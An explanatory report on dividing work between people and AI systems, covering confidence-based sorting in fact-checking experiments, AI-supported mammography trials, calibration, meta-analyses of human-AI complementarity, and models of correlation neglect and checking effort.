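Agarwal and colleagues also asked what people should see on the cases they decide. The curve suggests that exact figures are better than vague ones, although hiding the AI's figure could in theory help, because people may stop working when the AI seems sure. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it 100% than when it gave 50%. To compare exact and vague figures, suppose half of the statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see the exact figures are right 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average of 52.5% for every statement, the curve implies they would be right about 63% of the time.

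### Five policies

The curve can predict the accuracy of an untried policy if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI arrived at it or how the screen words it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second experiment in September 2024. Each of the 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Cases the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
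|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and show | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Sort only | Below about 40% or above 68% | The average for these cases, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Show only | None | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Stoplight | None | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| No AI | None | The share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

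The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decides. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The least accurate prediction was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are slightly easier for people too.

Sorting worked better than showing people the AI's probability on every case, and it took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added 0.2 points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. Those probabilities are close to 50%, so they are of little use to people. When people had to make every decision themselves, showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by more than three points, and a simple three-level signal did just as well as the exact figure.

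Combining the two opinions better would hardly have helped. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that weighed each participant's judgment against the AI's probability, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Earlier work by Agarwal and other colleagues found that professional radiologists instead gave too little weight to the AI.

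People also need to add enough accuracy to justify their time. Sorting cases without showing people the AI's view was 1.4 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI and took 16 seconds of human time per statement, or about 19 minutes for each additional correct verdict. That would be well worth the time for a diagnosis, but not for most trivia.

The participants were not experts, and without AI they were barely more accurate than someone answering "true" every time, which would have been right 65.4% of the time. Professional fact-checkers might reasonably be given a larger share of the cases. The experiment is better evidence for the method, which an organisation can repeat with its own staff and cases, than for the particular thresholds.

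### The same calculation with a stronger AI

Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on a random sample of 5,000 of the statements. They combined the new model's probabilities with the curve from July 2024 rather than running a new experiment.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
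| Best mix of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mix beats full automation by more than two points with GPT-4o, but by less than half a point with Sol, because people are only slightly better than Sol on most of the cases that still go to them. Requiring a person to make every decision helped slightly with GPT-4o but loses more than three points with Sol.

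Even the small remaining advantage may be overestimated. The calculation assumes that people who see a 50% from Sol would be as accurate as people who saw a 50% from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o couldn't search the web and the participants could, so they could often look up information it lacked. Sol has already searched, so a statement that still gets a 50% is probably hard for people too.

Faulty labels make the comparison uncertain too. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found the database's label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%. A benefit of less than half a point is hard to measure with labels this unreliable.

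### Sorting the second readings

An organisation can also use an AI's confidence to decide how much checking each case gets. In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, the second as a check on the first. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system called Transpara to choose which mammograms needed two readings.

The system gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each level. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, one radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. In earlier studies of past scans, the top tenth had contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening found. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one cancer in every 19 scans in the top tenth and about one in every 1,250 among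 the rest. A second reading is therefore far more likely to be useful in the top tenth.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in the Lancet in January 2026. The table adds counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

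| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, that screening found. It corresponds to the detection rate, q. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, and it corresponds to one minus the false alarm rate, f.

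Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the trial passed its main test. Its designers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading, and the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. That is good evidence that interval cancers did not become much more common. Both ecancer and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* report a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so the evidence that they became rarer is weak.

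The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that would have surfaced after the two years, in which case finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm.

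It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from sorting. The radiologists could see every scan's risk score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the system marked suspicious areas on the image. Lång and colleagues also told the radiologists to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for more tests, unless the result was obviously a false alarm. A trial with separate groups for sorting and for showing the AI's results, like the fact-checking experiment, could have measured each effect.

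### Removing the last reader

If one radiologist reads every scan, sorting can save at most about half of the readings, and MASAI's 44% is already close to that. Saving more would mean leaving some scans to the AI alone. MASAI did not test this, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals. The trial showed that most scans can do without a second radiologist, but a scan left to the AI alone would have no radiologist to catch what the AI missed.

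In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to scans from 2004 to 2021. Leaving unread the 70% of scans that it rated lowest for cancer risk would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8%. Those scans also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but radiologists had not caught these at screening either, so skipping the scans would not have increased the number missed.

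This group has about one cancer per 6,650 scans. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading a scan the AI had tagged as normal. At that speed, a single reader would spend about 72 hours for each cancer found. That may be worth it, but a programme short of radiologists might save more lives by using those hours elsewhere.

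The German study also suggests that a single reader gives less protection than people might assume. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. In a modelled scenario where nobody read the scans tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total, screening with AI still found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it and recalled 15% fewer women.

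A Spanish trial tested this prospectively on 31,301 women. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the others with its help. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so the trial could compare both methods on the same women. The AI method reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But according to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, which exceeded the trial's limit.

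The extra recalls came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. Leaving the other scans unread did not directly add to them, since the AI can't recall a woman whose scan it has cleared. The two changes could therefore be separated, with the AI clearing low-risk scans and radiologists applying a stricter standard for recall to the rest. The trial's results on cancers found are encouraging for this design, but they cover only cancers found at screening and so leave out any that both methods missed.

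British researchers are taking a smaller step. They will test AI in place of the second reader in a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). One radiologist would still read each scan, so even a very good result would not show whether AI could replace that radiologist too.

### When the confidence figures are wrong

Sorting depends on the AI's confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence never reaches the people who might have caught it. Suppose the law firm's AI reports 97% confidence in a group of answers, but only 90% of them are right. Chow's rule would let the AI answer, because the expected loss appears to be $60 per question and referral costs $160. The true expected loss is $200, so the firm loses an average of $40 more per question than if it had referred them.

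The usual remedy is to *recalibrate* the AI by collecting cases with known answers, grouping them by the AI's stated confidence, and replacing each stated figure with the share that turned out right. If the firm checks 100 answers from the 97% group and finds ten errors instead of the expected three, it should treat 97% as 90% and refer those cases. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using 200 groups of about 210 labelled statements each. Most organisations will have far less data, so they will need fewer and wider groups.

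Recalibration corrects confidence figures but can't add information they lack. Agarwal and colleagues first calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. When they instead asked the same model to state a probability, its accuracy after recalibration fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. Answering "true" every time would have scored about 66%. The accuracy of the best mix of people and AI fell from 75.7% to 70.7%. How they obtained the confidence figure mattered more than whether they sorted cases by it.

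Current reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol don't readily supply next-word probabilities, so users who want to sort cases by confidence have to ask the model for a figure. Agarwal and colleagues report that Sol's figures often look rounded. If a model gives 95% to everything from fairly safe to almost certain, the user can't separate those cases. After recalibration, Sol's figures were still informative enough to leave only 13.9% of cases to people, but this doesn't establish that a user can take a stated 95% from Sol at face value.

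An AI's confidence can also be more accurate for one kind of verdict than another. It might be reliable when it answers yes with 95% confidence but overconfident when it answers no with 95% confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

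Costs also change. If a busy week doubles the cost of referral to $320, the law firm's threshold should fall from 92% to 84%. With calibrated probabilities, working out the new threshold takes one line of arithmetic, but a system that has learned to defer at one cost may need retraining. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose predicting the outcome of each possible arrangement, including different ways of showing people the AI's advice, so that the user can enter a new cost later. They tested this using a simulator, past decisions by radiologists, and house-price predictions.

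A change in the cases is harder to notice. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and the AI could give misleading scores to images from a new machine. One warning sign, which can be checked without any diagnoses, is a shift in the distribution of scores. If the share of scans with a score of 10 jumps from 10% to 15%, either the group of women being screened has changed or the AI is scoring scans differently, and somebody should find out which. But the scores can also become less accurate while their distribution stays the same.

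Selective automation makes this kind of failure easy to miss, because people see only the cases on which the AI was unsure. The law firm could learn a lot about its 100 hard questions and nothing about the other 900, so the random sample it checks for drift has to include some of the confident answers.

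## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Selective automation gives each case to either the AI or a person. A lawyer could instead form an opinion on every case, look at the AI's answer and then decide. The result is called *complementarity* if the pair does better than either does alone. *Augmentation* is weaker and requires only that the pair do better than the person alone.

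Suppose a lawyer is right 80% of the time, an AI 85% and the two together 83%. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the pair does better than the lawyer alone but worse than the AI alone. A firm that only compared its lawyers' work with and without AI would see a gain of three points, and might never find out that the AI alone would have been five points better than the lawyers. Comparing the pair with the person alone is right where the law requires a person to decide, but a gain on that comparison is no reason to keep a person involved where the AI could decide alone.

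### Disagreements decide the result

Suppose that the lawyer and the AI separately judge whether 100 old rulings are still good law.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Lawyer wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The lawyer and the AI give the same answer on 75 of the 100 rulings, and 70 of those shared answers are right. Having both opinions can help only with the other 25 rulings. If the lawyer always accepts the AI's answer, the pair gets 85 right, the same as the AI alone. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 82 or 83 on average. To beat the AI, the pair has to settle at least 16 of the 25 disagreements correctly, and settling all of them correctly would give 95.

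The lawyer and the AI can therefore do better together than either alone only if the lawyer is right on some cases where the AI is wrong, and the pair can tell which cases these are. If the AI had been right on all 80 rulings the lawyer got right, no way of choosing between their answers could have beaten the AI.

The pair's answers differ from the AI's only where the lawyer overrules it, so the pair beats the AI if more than half of the overrulings are right. Likewise, the pair beats the lawyer if the lawyer is right to give way to the AI more than half of the time. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that a pair that never changes an answer they agree on achieves complementarity exactly when it meets both conditions.

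The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to overrule it correctly. If the AI were right on 95 of the rulings and its errors were independent of the lawyer's, the two would disagree on about 23 rulings, and the AI would be right on 19 of them. A lawyer who overruled the AI at random among those 23 would be wrong about five times out of six.

### How much a pair can gain

When a pair chooses between two answers, it can't be right more often than at least one partner is. This ceiling depends on how often both are wrong:

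share both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate partners always err on the same cases. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, the ceiling falls quickly as ρ rises.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Ceiling for the pair |
|---|---|---|
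| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

Even with independent errors, a pair will rarely get close to the ceiling, because that requires picking the right partner in every disagreement. If the strength of each partner's evidence follows a bell curve and both partners know how strong their own evidence is, a pair using the best possible weighting is right about 88% of the time and settles roughly three-quarters of its disagreements correctly.

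*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that when the partners' errors are too strongly correlated, no way of weighing their confidence can make the team more accurate than its better partner. The general point is sound, but the paper's formula for a team's best accuracy is wrong. For two independent partners who are each 80% accurate, it gives 97.7%, which is above the ceiling of 96%, the chance that at least one of them is right.

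Campagner and colleagues counted the right and wrong answers in seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The last two columns below come from those counts.

| Task | Person | AI | Pair | At least one right | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 41% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 46% |
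| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 39% |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 83% |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were usually wrong when they overruled it, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI and usually right to overrule it, and the pair did better than either alone. In every study, at least one partner was right much more often than the pair was. For knee scans, at least one was right 95% of the time, while the pair was right 77% of the time.

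Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by the paper's own counts, clinicians in those four studies kept their own diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The AI was right in most of those disagreements, so the clinicians would have done better if they had deferred to it more often.

The gains in the last three studies may not all come from the AI, because the clinicians also had a second look at each case. In the colorectal study, they corrected 245 of their own diagnoses even though the AI had made the same mistake. The spinal study was small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

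### Two reviews of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older AI that did not generate text or images. The same researchers then built a system that automatically combines studies of generative AI and keeps adding new ones. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to 26 October 2026.

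Both reviews measure results with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a review combine experiments that measured accuracy, speed or quality on different scales. Each value of g is an "effect size", and one experiment can supply several.

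| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes in the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better partner working alone. The plausible ranges for all four figures exclude zero. The reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

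The 2026 review has 1,955 effect sizes comparing a person and an AI together with a person alone (augmentation), but only 171 comparing them with the better of the two alone (complementarity), because few experiments measured how well the AI did alone. Those 171 come from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

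Results also vary widely around the averages. The 2026 review estimates that about 93% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error (the I² statistic). A firm therefore can't take −0.35 as a forecast for its own work and needs to know what separates the successes from the failures.

The 2024 review gives the clearest answer. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research group found both results using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

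Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A rough calculation, which assumes that people's errors and the AI's were independent, fits this: people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds, but only about 60% for hotel reviews. To beat the better partner, they needed 61% for birds and 69% for hotel reviews. People were worse at the hotel review task and also needed to choose better there, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

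The type of task also mattered in the 2024 results. Pairs did worse on decisions than the better partner alone (−0.27). The result for creating content was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In the 2026 review, pairs did better when people and AI divided the work into subtasks. This finding is exploratory, as the researchers say, because they tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of factors. The p-value for the link between divided work and complementarity was 0.031, and testing ten irrelevant factors would produce at least one p-value that low about 27% of the time. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using more skilled people. The idea makes sense, since a person who does only the parts people do better has fewer chances to overrule the AI wrongly, but controlled experiments need to test it.

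For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers did what they call a sanity check on 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also checked the means, standard deviations and sample sizes extracted from another 30 papers and found no errors. That is reassuring, but with only 30 papers checked, the true share of papers with errors could still be nearly 10%. The close match with the earlier review, which people compiled by hand, is better evidence that the 2026 review is broadly right.

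### Counting the same evidence twice

People often do a poor job of combining an AI's opinion with their own because the two opinions share information. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI has only reread the test result that the doctor relied on, its agreement leaves the chance at 6.5%. A doctor who thinks the chance is 83% and treats these patients will treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one.

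Treating the AI's advice as independent of what one already knows is called *correlation neglect*. The doctor's example comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simple model to show when the harm from this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. In the model, a person estimates a number, such as the size of a tumour, and the average squared error measures how far off the estimates are. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

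The model measures evidence by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Say that the person's background knowledge and own evidence each have a precision of 1. The AI has the same background knowledge, and its evidence has a precision of a. The average squared errors are then:

person alone = 1/2

AI alone = 1/(1 + a)

pair with correlation neglect = 1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)²

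The first term for the pair is the error it would have if the AI's evidence were all new. The second is the error added by overlap, because shared evidence provides no new information and the person counts it twice. With λ = 0.67, the formulas give the following errors. The last column shows the error a person could achieve by allowing for the overlap perfectly.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Pair with correlation neglect | Pair without it |
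|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

With the weakest AI, the person does better ignoring the advice, since two-thirds of it is information the person already has. The middle AI adds enough new information that the pair does better than either alone. The strongest AI also helps the person, but the pair does worse than the AI alone because the person counts their shared information twice.

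How wide each range is depends on the overlap.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, even a weak AI helps. With the precisions used here, the pair is never the best choice once the overlap exceeds 0.75, so the more accurate of the two should decide alone.

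Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, provided the AI keeps using the same kinds of information. If people also keep counting evidence twice, a sufficiently good AI will always do better alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would still improve on the AI, but perhaps not by much. In the last row of the first table, perfect use of the person's evidence cuts the error by less than 2%, which may not be worth the person's time.

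The model gives reason to train AI to predict what people miss, and to design screens that separate new information from what the user already knows. It also explains how an AI can score higher on a benchmark without becoming a better adviser, since the improvement may come from information its users already had. But Amin and colleagues haven't measured the overlap between what the AI and its users know in any real job. They also assume that people know how accurate the AI is and weigh its advice as they should weigh independent evidence of the same accuracy, which may not be true of real experts.

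### Radiologists with and without AI

A large experiment found that professional radiologists double-counted evidence and trusted the AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. (The paper first appeared in 2023, before two of its four authors ran the fact-checking experiment.) Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, was given only the image.

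Some radiologists saw different patients in each experimental condition. Others assessed the same patients in all four, with at least two weeks between repeat readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A third group read each X-ray without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

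The researchers scored the AI and the radiologists by how often they gave a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and a radiologist's estimates scored 0.88, so the two estimates drew on partly different information. The researchers also measured how extra information changed the gap between a radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly reduce this gap on average, while seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced it by 4%.

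The AI's advice moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's own. The advice helped when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely but did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, when ideally both would be 1. At that weight, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by 1.8. The harm came from correlation neglect rather than from this underweighting, which can't by itself make advice harmful because the advice still moves a person in the right direction, but not far enough.

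Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%, which is probably a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. But a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as new evidence will notice that it is higher than the usual 10% and raise the estimate, to 59% with the weights above. In the data, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

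For most patients, it was therefore best to have either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Many more patients would have benefited from a radiologist with AI support if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. They had read about the AI's accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output, so a short introduction evidently isn't enough to teach radiologists how to do this. An AI that also read the clinical history could change the result in either direction, because it would be more accurate but would share more of its information with the radiologist.

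*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see which radiologists benefited. It included all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability, while the original study concentrated on two broad conditions. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it.

Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate without it, or if they were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. The gain was about 0.7 points larger for each standard deviation of lower accuracy and 0.5 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration, with the other held constant. With a more detailed measure of calibration, the link was smaller and statistically uncertain. These are associations, so they don't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI. But the calibration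 result makes sense, because someone who knows how often they are wrong has a better idea of when to defer to the AI.

### Should the person be removed?

If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone on tasks with known answers, an organisation that cares only about average accuracy should remove the person. In the hotel-review experiment, removing the people would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73% and saved all their time, even though keeping them might seem safer.

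The same argument is weaker where some errors matter far more than others. Suppose that over 1,000 cases, an AI alone makes 50 errors, two of which cost $100,000 each and the rest $2,000 each. A person and the AI together make 60 errors, each costing $2,000. The pair is less accurate, but its errors cost $120,000 in total, compared with $296,000 for the AI alone. This example doesn't show that people actually catch the worst errors. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly caution that their 2024 result covers only the aspects of performance that researchers chose to measure. An organisation would have to compare both the number and the cost of errors under each arrangement.

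In ordinary work, the right answer may be unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI that hospitals use to look for blood clots in the lungs. In 54% of the follow-up scans done after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both agreed that there was no clot. Many of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment may also have cleared real clots before the second scan. Patients who had a second scan may also differ from those who didn't. Because such records can't show who was right, they can't show whether the AI would do better alone.

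Average results are also a poor guide to performance on unusual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema this week, and an observer who knows he has just broken his leg. If one case in 200 is like this, a test with 100 cases will probably contain none. A person who recognised such cases would be useful, but this is a weak argument for letting people overrule an AI freely, because they also see exceptions that aren't there. Most overrulings in the knee-scan study were wrong.

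How often people need to be right when they overrule the AI depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a correct overruling saves $10,000 and a wrong one costs $1,000, overruling is worthwhile when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. An organisation could also let people overrule the AI only when they can name a relevant fact it didn't have, such as the broken leg or a patient's history. This would limit double counting, though none of these experiments tested it.

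A pair may also fail because of how it works together. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. The poor average is therefore evidence against having a person decide after seeing the AI's output, and removing the person is only one alternative. In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the cases between people and AI was more accurate than showing people the AI's probability on every case.

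Small changes in what people see can matter too. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better when they knew the AI had passed them a case but didn't see its prediction, and others in which changing the confidence figure on the screen changed people's judgments. An organisation thinking of removing the person could first have staff record their own answers before seeing the AI's, then check a sample of the disagreements. If the staff are right in a quarter of them, they can correct some of the AI's errors, even if the pair is currently less accurate than the AI alone, and the organisation can look for what those cases have in common. If the staff are almost never right, better screens or training won't make the pair more accurate than the AI.

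## The person as checker: effort, incentives and skill

The break-even rule treated the detection rate, q, as fixed for a given check. When the checker is a person, q depends on that person's effort, and people make less effort when checking is tedious and nobody can tell whether they did it. A firm that plans on catching 80% of errors may therefore catch far fewer. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent less time on a statement when the AI seemed certain.

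*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and then how much effort to put into checking the AI's result. The employer cares about the results but can't directly control either decision.

### How much checking a rational worker does

In the paper's main example, effort, s, runs from 0 to 1, and full effort costs the worker one unit of utility. The detection rate is

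q = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as)

where a is the worker's checking ability, which also runs from 0 to 1. Each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. At a = 1, a quarter of full effort catches 33% of the AI's errors, half catches 50% and full effort catches 67%.

The worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. Workers succeed 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A task done by hand costs 5 × (1 − efficiency), so it costs 2.5 for a worker whose efficiency is 0.5, while running the AI costs nothing. This worker's utility is then:

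by hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

AI, unchecked: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

The worker prefers the AI, although it fails more often, because it saves effort. Checking its results may be better still. Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, which is worth 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for redoing the task. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. The first bit of checking effort raises q, the share of errors caught, at a rate of 2a, where a is the worker's ability. That effort is therefore worth 5.6a per unit, but each unit also lowers the worker's payoff by 1, so a worker with an ability below about 0.18 does best not to check at all.

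The employer has more at stake. It gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

| Arrangement | AI errors caught | Tasks that succeed | Worker's utility | Employer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, checking ability below 0.18 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checking ability 0.3 | 23% | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| AI, checking ability 1 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

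Whether the AI leaves the employer better or worse off than having no AI depends on how good the checker is. Workers with abilities between 0.18 and about 0.37 do check the AI's work, but too little to make up for its lower accuracy, so the employer would still be better off if they worked by hand.

The worker and the employer would choose different amounts of checking. If a worker with an ability of 0.15 checked with full effort, the employer's value would rise from 4.9 to 6.1, but the worker's utility would fall from 3.1 to 2.7. *AI Debt* compares such cases to a loan that someone other than the borrower repays. Some of its examples come from legal practice, where a lawyer can save an hour by not checking a brief and make the opposing side lose a day.

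### How a better AI can lower quality

In this model, delegating is either better or worse than working by hand for every task of the same kind, so the worker hands over all of them or none. A small change can therefore reverse the choice. Among poor checkers, a worker with an efficiency of 0.73 does everything by hand and is worth 7.1 to the employer, while one at 0.71 hands everything over unchecked and is worth 4.9. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply with the share of tasks delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual, but the employer can still lose.

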